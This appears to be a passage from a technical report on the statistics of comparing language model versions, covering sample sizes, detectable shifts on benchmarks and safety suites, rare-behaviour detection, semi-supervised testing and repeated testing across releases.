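Prompts can also come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large as when the questions were treated as independent. For MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, it was almost twice as large. All the prompts in such a group belong in the same fold.

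A published figure can be hard to interpret when its units are unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses out of 1,640. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that ever lead to a harmful response (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but not how often a user would receive one.

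### More prompts or more answers

Let both versions answer the same m prompts r times each, and let a score between 0 and 1 measure some behaviour. The estimated shift is the new version's average score minus the old version's. Its variance is

τ²/m + 2σ²/(mr).

- τ² is the variance of the true shift from one prompt to another. If an update lowers the rate of mentioning obstacles by 15 points on half the prompts and raises it by 5 points on the rest, the average shift is −5 points and τ is 10 points, or 0.1.
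- σ² is the average variance of a single answer's score around the expected score for its prompt and version. For a yes-or-no score with probability p, it is p(1 − p), so a σ² of 0.2 corresponds to a p of about 0.72 or 0.28. The factor 2 appears because the answers of both versions vary.

The first term drops out if the tester wants a conclusion about these m prompts only, because the prompts are then fixed. It also drops out if the update shifts every prompt equally. This includes identical versions, where every shift is zero, so a test of exact equality can set its threshold from the second term alone.

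The table gives the shift that a one-sided test at the 5% level detects with 80% power when τ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.2. This shift equals 2.487 standard errors.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt from each version | Detectable shift | Same, for these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 11.3 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 10 | 3.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 3.6 points | 3.5 points |

With 2,000 answers per version, new prompts are better than repeated ones, but only slightly. If prompts cost nothing, one answer per prompt is always the best use of a fixed number of answers, as *Language Model Maps* shows for a related estimate (*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026)). But good prompts are often expensive. If writing a prompt costs c times as much as getting one answer from each version, the cheapest design has

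r = √(2σ²c/τ²).

With the values above and c = 10, that is 20 answers per prompt.

Repeated answers help less as τ grows. In Miller's example, with τ = 1/3 and 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the difference a two-sided test can detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6. A τ this large is plausible for two unrelated models, which do poorly on different questions.

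Two versions of one model are usually more alike. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from the randomness of the answers. The example with τ = 0.1 has nearly the same ratio. Averaging each question's results over five neighbouring checkpoints raised the difference between two runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Wang measured only correctness, so a tester who scores something else, such as tone or candour, should estimate τ and σ² from a pilot with several answers per prompt.

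Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce σ². Suppose the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so each question's expected score becomes 0 or 1. The randomness within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The tester would also be studying a different version of the model from the one users see.

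When the service reports token probabilities and the first token determines the answer, a better method is to use the probability itself as the score. This removes σ² without changing the model. With 200 prompts and τ = 0.1, the detectable shift falls to 1.8 points. The method doesn't work when the model reasons before answering.

Prompt wording is another source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of calls among questions, wordings and repeats on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Starting from a pilot of 30 questions, the method added the other 170 available questions before any new wordings. After that, only new wordings could reduce the error further.

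### What current evaluation sets can detect

Many current evaluation sets are small. Wang notes that leading tests of agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that Terminal-Bench, whose tasks use a command line, has fewer than 100. Kaur calculated the power of eight safety suites that ranged from 250 to 2,100 prompts.

The table applies the formula above to some of these sets, again with τ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.2. The last column gives Kaur's figures for the harder task of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% harm rate.

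| Evaluation set | Prompts | Detectable shift, one answer each | Detectable shift, ten answers each | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | under 100 | over 15.9 points | over 5.6 points | – |
| XSTest | 250 | 10.1 points | 3.5 points | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 8.0 points | 2.8 points | 18.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 7.1 points | 2.5 points | – |
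| AdvBench | 520 | 7.0 points | 2.4 points | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 3.5 points | 1.2 points | 59.3% |

Using the same τ and σ² for all these sets is a simplification, because they measure different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is multiple choice. The shared values are probably pessimistic for accuracy scores. Wang found that the variance of the difference between two models on a question is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. This is at most 0.25, compared with 0.41 in the example. By this rule, a test on SWE-bench Verified can detect a shift of 5.6 points at 50% accuracy and 3.3 points at 90%.

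So most of these sets can detect a 12-point shift, the size of the drift Kaplan measured in the fully harmful fine-tune of Qwen with reasoning on. Detecting a 5-point shift takes about 1,000 prompts with one answer each, or a smaller set with repeated answers. Miller similarly recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when the answers themselves add no noise.

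None of the eight suites is large enough to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate. According to Kaur, 80% power requires 3,679 prompts per version. If the harm rate is 8%, four of the suites are large enough to detect a halving. These harm rates are assumed because developers have published few measurements, but the required sample sizes follow directly from them.

Bounding one version's harm rate takes much less data than comparing two versions' rates. If a version gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. A version with a true rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 299 prompts. But if two versions both give no harmful answers to 520 prompts, that doesn't show they are equally safe, because one rate could be several times the other with both below 0.57%.

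Kaplan also ran 35 HarmBench requests without paraphrases, where the smallest detectable shift in the refusal rate was 11 to 23 points. For the measure of declining unneeded resources, Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point shift would take 50 to 140 questions, depending on the model, with each question asked in six wordings. Raising the power from 80% to 95% makes the smallest detectable shift 1.29 times as large for the same number of questions, or requires about 1.66 times as many questions to detect the same shift.

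A search for unknown effects needs even more data. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for concepts in an input that change a model's decisions, and tests 30 to 190 candidates per model with a Bonferroni correction. Its final stage uses 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs. If the decision differs between the two inputs in 20% of pairs, the smallest difference that 2,500 pairs can detect is 2.5 points for a single concept, or 3.9 points after a correction for 100 concepts. The 52 biases it reports range from 1.5 to 6.0 points, and for 17 of them the 95% interval includes zero.

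### Rare behaviours

Suppose an update raises the rate of some dangerous behaviour from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the tester knows what to look for and can recognise it reliably, the number of independent outputs needed from each version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [0.001 × 0.999 + 0.003 × 0.997]/0.002²,

or about 6,170. This sample would contain about 6 cases from the old version and 19 from the new. (With so few cases the normal approximation is rough, and an exact test needs somewhat more.) A tester who uses half the data to discover the behaviour and half to test for it needs twice as many outputs, about 12,340 per version, and that assumes the discovery succeeds.

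Cross-fitting uses every output in the test, but it may not avoid the doubling, because the distinguisher still has to learn the behaviour from the training folds. With 6,170 outputs per version and five folds, each training set has nearly 10,000 outputs but only about 5 cases of the behaviour from the old version and 15 from the new. If the distinguisher's inputs also include 1,000 irrelevant features that are equally rare, about 13 of them will, by chance, be skewed toward the new version at least as strongly as the real one.

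With 1,000 outputs per version, a more usual number, the test is very unlikely to detect the change. The training folds contain on average 0.8 cases from the old version and 2.4 from the new. In about 27% of training sets, the new version shows no more cases than the old, so the training data contain no evidence of the increase. Even a perfect detector of the behaviour, applied without any training to all 1,000 outputs from each version, would give an exact test only about 8% power.

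Averaging over more splits doesn't help either, because every split draws on the same few cases. The tester needs more outputs, prompts that provoke the behaviour more often, or a detector trained on other data. Kaur makes a similar point about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failed attempt is as much evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts are that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. An attempt here means a whole campaign, so a hundred prompts that each build on the last count as one trial.

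### Choosing a procedure

The tester can work down this list and stop at the first case that applies.

1. **The tester can name the change.** Score every output for it and don't split. To detect a fall in the mention rate from 90% to 85%, about 540 reports per version are enough.
2. **The tester can list several possible changes.** Fix the list of scores or kernels in advance, apply them all to every output, and correct for the number of tests or calibrate the combination by permutation.
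3. **Other data are available for training.** Train the distinguisher on outputs from earlier updates, or on extra outputs of the two current versions, and keep the whole evaluation sample for the test.
4. **The sample is too small to learn from.** Use a fixed general statistic, such as the Hamming test that Gao and colleagues ran on 250 answers per version. It may miss the change, but a distinguisher that has seen only a handful of examples probably will too.
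5. **The sample is large and training takes seconds.** Use repeated cross-fitting with prompts as the unit, and get the p-value by swapping version labels within prompts and repeating the whole procedure.
6. **The sample is large and training is slow.** Use one split, and record the random seed and the share for training before looking at any results.

The fourth case depends on a guess about the size of the change. If the change is common, a few hundred prompts may contain enough examples. If it is rare, the tester can multiply its rate by the number of training outputs, as in the calculation above, and judge whether a person could learn the pattern from that many examples.

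When a tester is looking for a subtle change, the permutation threshold in the fifth case is worth its computing time, because the normal threshold that Chen and Lei use can be wrong when the versions are identical. If the tester already knows that the versions differ clearly and wants a lower bound on the difference, the normal threshold with a single round of cross-fitting is good enough.

Repeated splits without permutation suit a tester who can do dozens of training runs but not thousands, and who accepts that the conservative rules for combining p-values may reduce power.

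### Learning from earlier updates

A developer that releases a new version every month builds up pairs of versions it has already compared. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* describes two ways to use these pairs.

Meta kernel learning trains a neural network to a starting point from which a few more training steps on a small new sample produce a powerful kernel. Meta multi-kernel learning instead finds the best kernel for each earlier pair separately. It uses the new sample only to weight these kernels, and choosing 100 weights takes far less data than training a network.

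The main experiment compared images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, with images from CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to replicate it. The researchers constructed the earlier tasks from labelled CIFAR-10 training images. With 100 images per sample for training and 500 for testing, a deep kernel trained only on the new data had 22% power, compared with 67% for the first method and 73% for the second. An ordinary deep kernel trained on all of the CIFAR-10 images reached 33%, so most of the gain came from learning what differences between samples tend to look like, rather than from seeing more images.

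In a simulation with 210 observations per sample, using 10 to choose the kernel weights and the other 200 to test gave 79% power. Weighting all the kernels equally and testing on all 210 gave 78%. So when the earlier tasks are similar enough to the new one, the tester can do almost as well without splitting the data.

The gain from learning a kernel on earlier updates depends on how similar they are to the new one. The paper calls two tasks γ-related if no kernel's signal-to-noise ratio differs by more than γ between them, and its bound on the loss from using an earlier task grows in proportion to γ. If the last ten updates changed tone and length, a kernel learned from them may not respond to an update that makes the model less candid. A developer can cover more kinds of change by fine-tuning copies of its model to have specific faults and adding these to the collection of earlier updates.

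### Outputs that nobody has judged

Generating an answer often costs a fraction of a cent, while having an expert judge it may cost several dollars. At these prices, the tester can generate as many extra outputs as the distinguisher needs for training. These outputs don't need to be judged, because the distinguisher learns only from text and version labels, so the tester can use all the judged outputs in the test.

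Unjudged outputs can also make the test itself more precise. Lee, Shekhar and Kim (2026), in *A Semi-Supervised Kernel Two-Sample Test*, combine a small sample of expensive measurements with a large sample of cheap ones. For model outputs, the expensive measurement could be an expert's grade and the cheap one an automatic score. Let g be a prediction of the grade from the cheap score. For each version, the estimate of the average grade is

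(average of grade − g over the graded outputs) + (average of g over all outputs).

The second average has little noise because it covers many outputs, and the first corrects any bias in the predictions. With n graded outputs and M ungraded ones, the variance is

(variance that g can't explain)/n + (variance that g explains)/(n + M).

Suppose the tester has 500 graded and 9,500 ungraded reports from each version, and g explains half the variance in the grades. The estimate's variance is then 0.525 times that of the plain average, which is the precision that about 950 graded reports per version would give without g. If g explains none of the variance, the ungraded reports don't improve the estimate.

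The prediction g must also be estimated from the data. The researchers cross-fit it on two halves, so they never use an output's grade to train the prediction for that output. Their kernel test replaces the grade with the witness function of cross-MMD. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic has a standard normal distribution in large samples, provided that the predictions become accurate enough as the data grow.

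Shuffling the version labels would not give a valid threshold here, because the pairs of grade and cheap score may not be exchangeable between versions even when the null hypothesis about grades is true. For example, the new version might write longer reports of the same quality, which could change the cheap scores without changing the distribution of grades.

One experiment compared written descriptions of two groups of birds, with photographs as the cheap data. The semi-supervised test detected the difference between fish-eating and wetland birds 81% of the time, compared with 47% for cross-MMD and 63% for ordinary MMD with permutations. The other real data were pulsar signals and handwritten digits, not model outputs, for which the size of the gain depends on how well cheap scores predict expert grades. The graded outputs must also be selected at random, because if the experts begin with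 the most suspicious reports, the correction will not represent the rest.

For rare behaviours, a cheap filter can save more. Suppose a fixed filter flags 2% of all outputs and catches every case of the behaviour. The tester must still generate 6,170 outputs per version, but experts only need to read about 123 of them. If the filter misses some cases, they are left out for both versions, so the comparison remains valid for the kind it catches. The danger is that an update changes the behaviour into a form the filter misses.

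When the judge is a language model whose scores vary between runs, the tester could also use part of the budget to score the same output more than once. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among answers when some are harder to score consistently than others. Repetition is a poor use of the budget if the judge is already as consistent as Kaplan's classifier, which gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies.

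### Testing every release

Testing every monthly release at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent and the model's outputs never change. With weekly releases, the chance is 93%.

Dividing the level by 12 keeps the yearly false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but each test then needs about twice as much data for the same power. If the number of releases is unknown, the tester can give the k-th release a level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These levels add up to at most 5% over any number of releases, but the tenth release gets only 0.00045. A developer may prefer to accept one or two false alarms a year and follow each alarm with a second test on fresh prompts, which would confirm a false alarm only 5% of the time.

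Comparing each release only with the one before can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the mention rate falls by 1 point with every release, and the tester uses 2,000 prompts with one answer from each version, as in the earlier table. Each comparison with the previous release has 17% power, while a comparison of the fourth release with the version before the decline has 87%. It therefore makes sense to also test every release against one fixed, thoroughly studied version. If the tester reuses the same reference answers each time, an unlucky sample can cause several false alarms in a row. The Bonferroni correction allows for this.

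Checking the results while answers are still coming in is also a form of repeated testing, even within a single release. Checking five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate of an ordinary two-sided test from 5% to about 14%. The betting test that Richter and colleagues use allows a check after every prompt without this increase. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% across 12 releases, the tester can start a new stake for each release and require it to reach 240 instead of 20.

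When a service doesn't announce its releases, a change could come at any time, so a customer has to monitor it continuously. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends the betting approach to this case. A single stake may shrink to almost nothing during a long period without changes. If it has fallen to 0.001, it must grow 20,000-fold to reach an alarm threshold of 20. One solution is to start a new bet with every observation and add up all the stakes. If the alarm sounds when the sum reaches 10,000, false alarms come on average at least 10,000 observations apart, though over a long enough period one is almost certain to occur.

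Reusing held-out prompts for every release is safe only if the results don't influence the next version. Suppose a developer tries 20 candidate versions on 500 prompts and releases the one with the best score. If all 20 have a true pass rate of 80% and their scores vary independently, the winner will appear about 3.3 points better than it is. A later test on the same prompts may repeat part of this error, because the developer has selected a version that happens to do well on those prompts. The effect can build up over many releases even if no one trains on the prompts directly.

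Solving this problem requires new prompts, not just new answers to old ones. With a private pool of 6,000 prompts, a developer can use 500 new ones for each of 12 releases. After a set has been used for testing, it can be added to the training data for the next distinguisher, so the prompts are reused but no distinguisher is tested on prompts it was trained on. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain held-out sets under controlled access, and that developers state the smallest difference of interest and the decision rule before they run the test.
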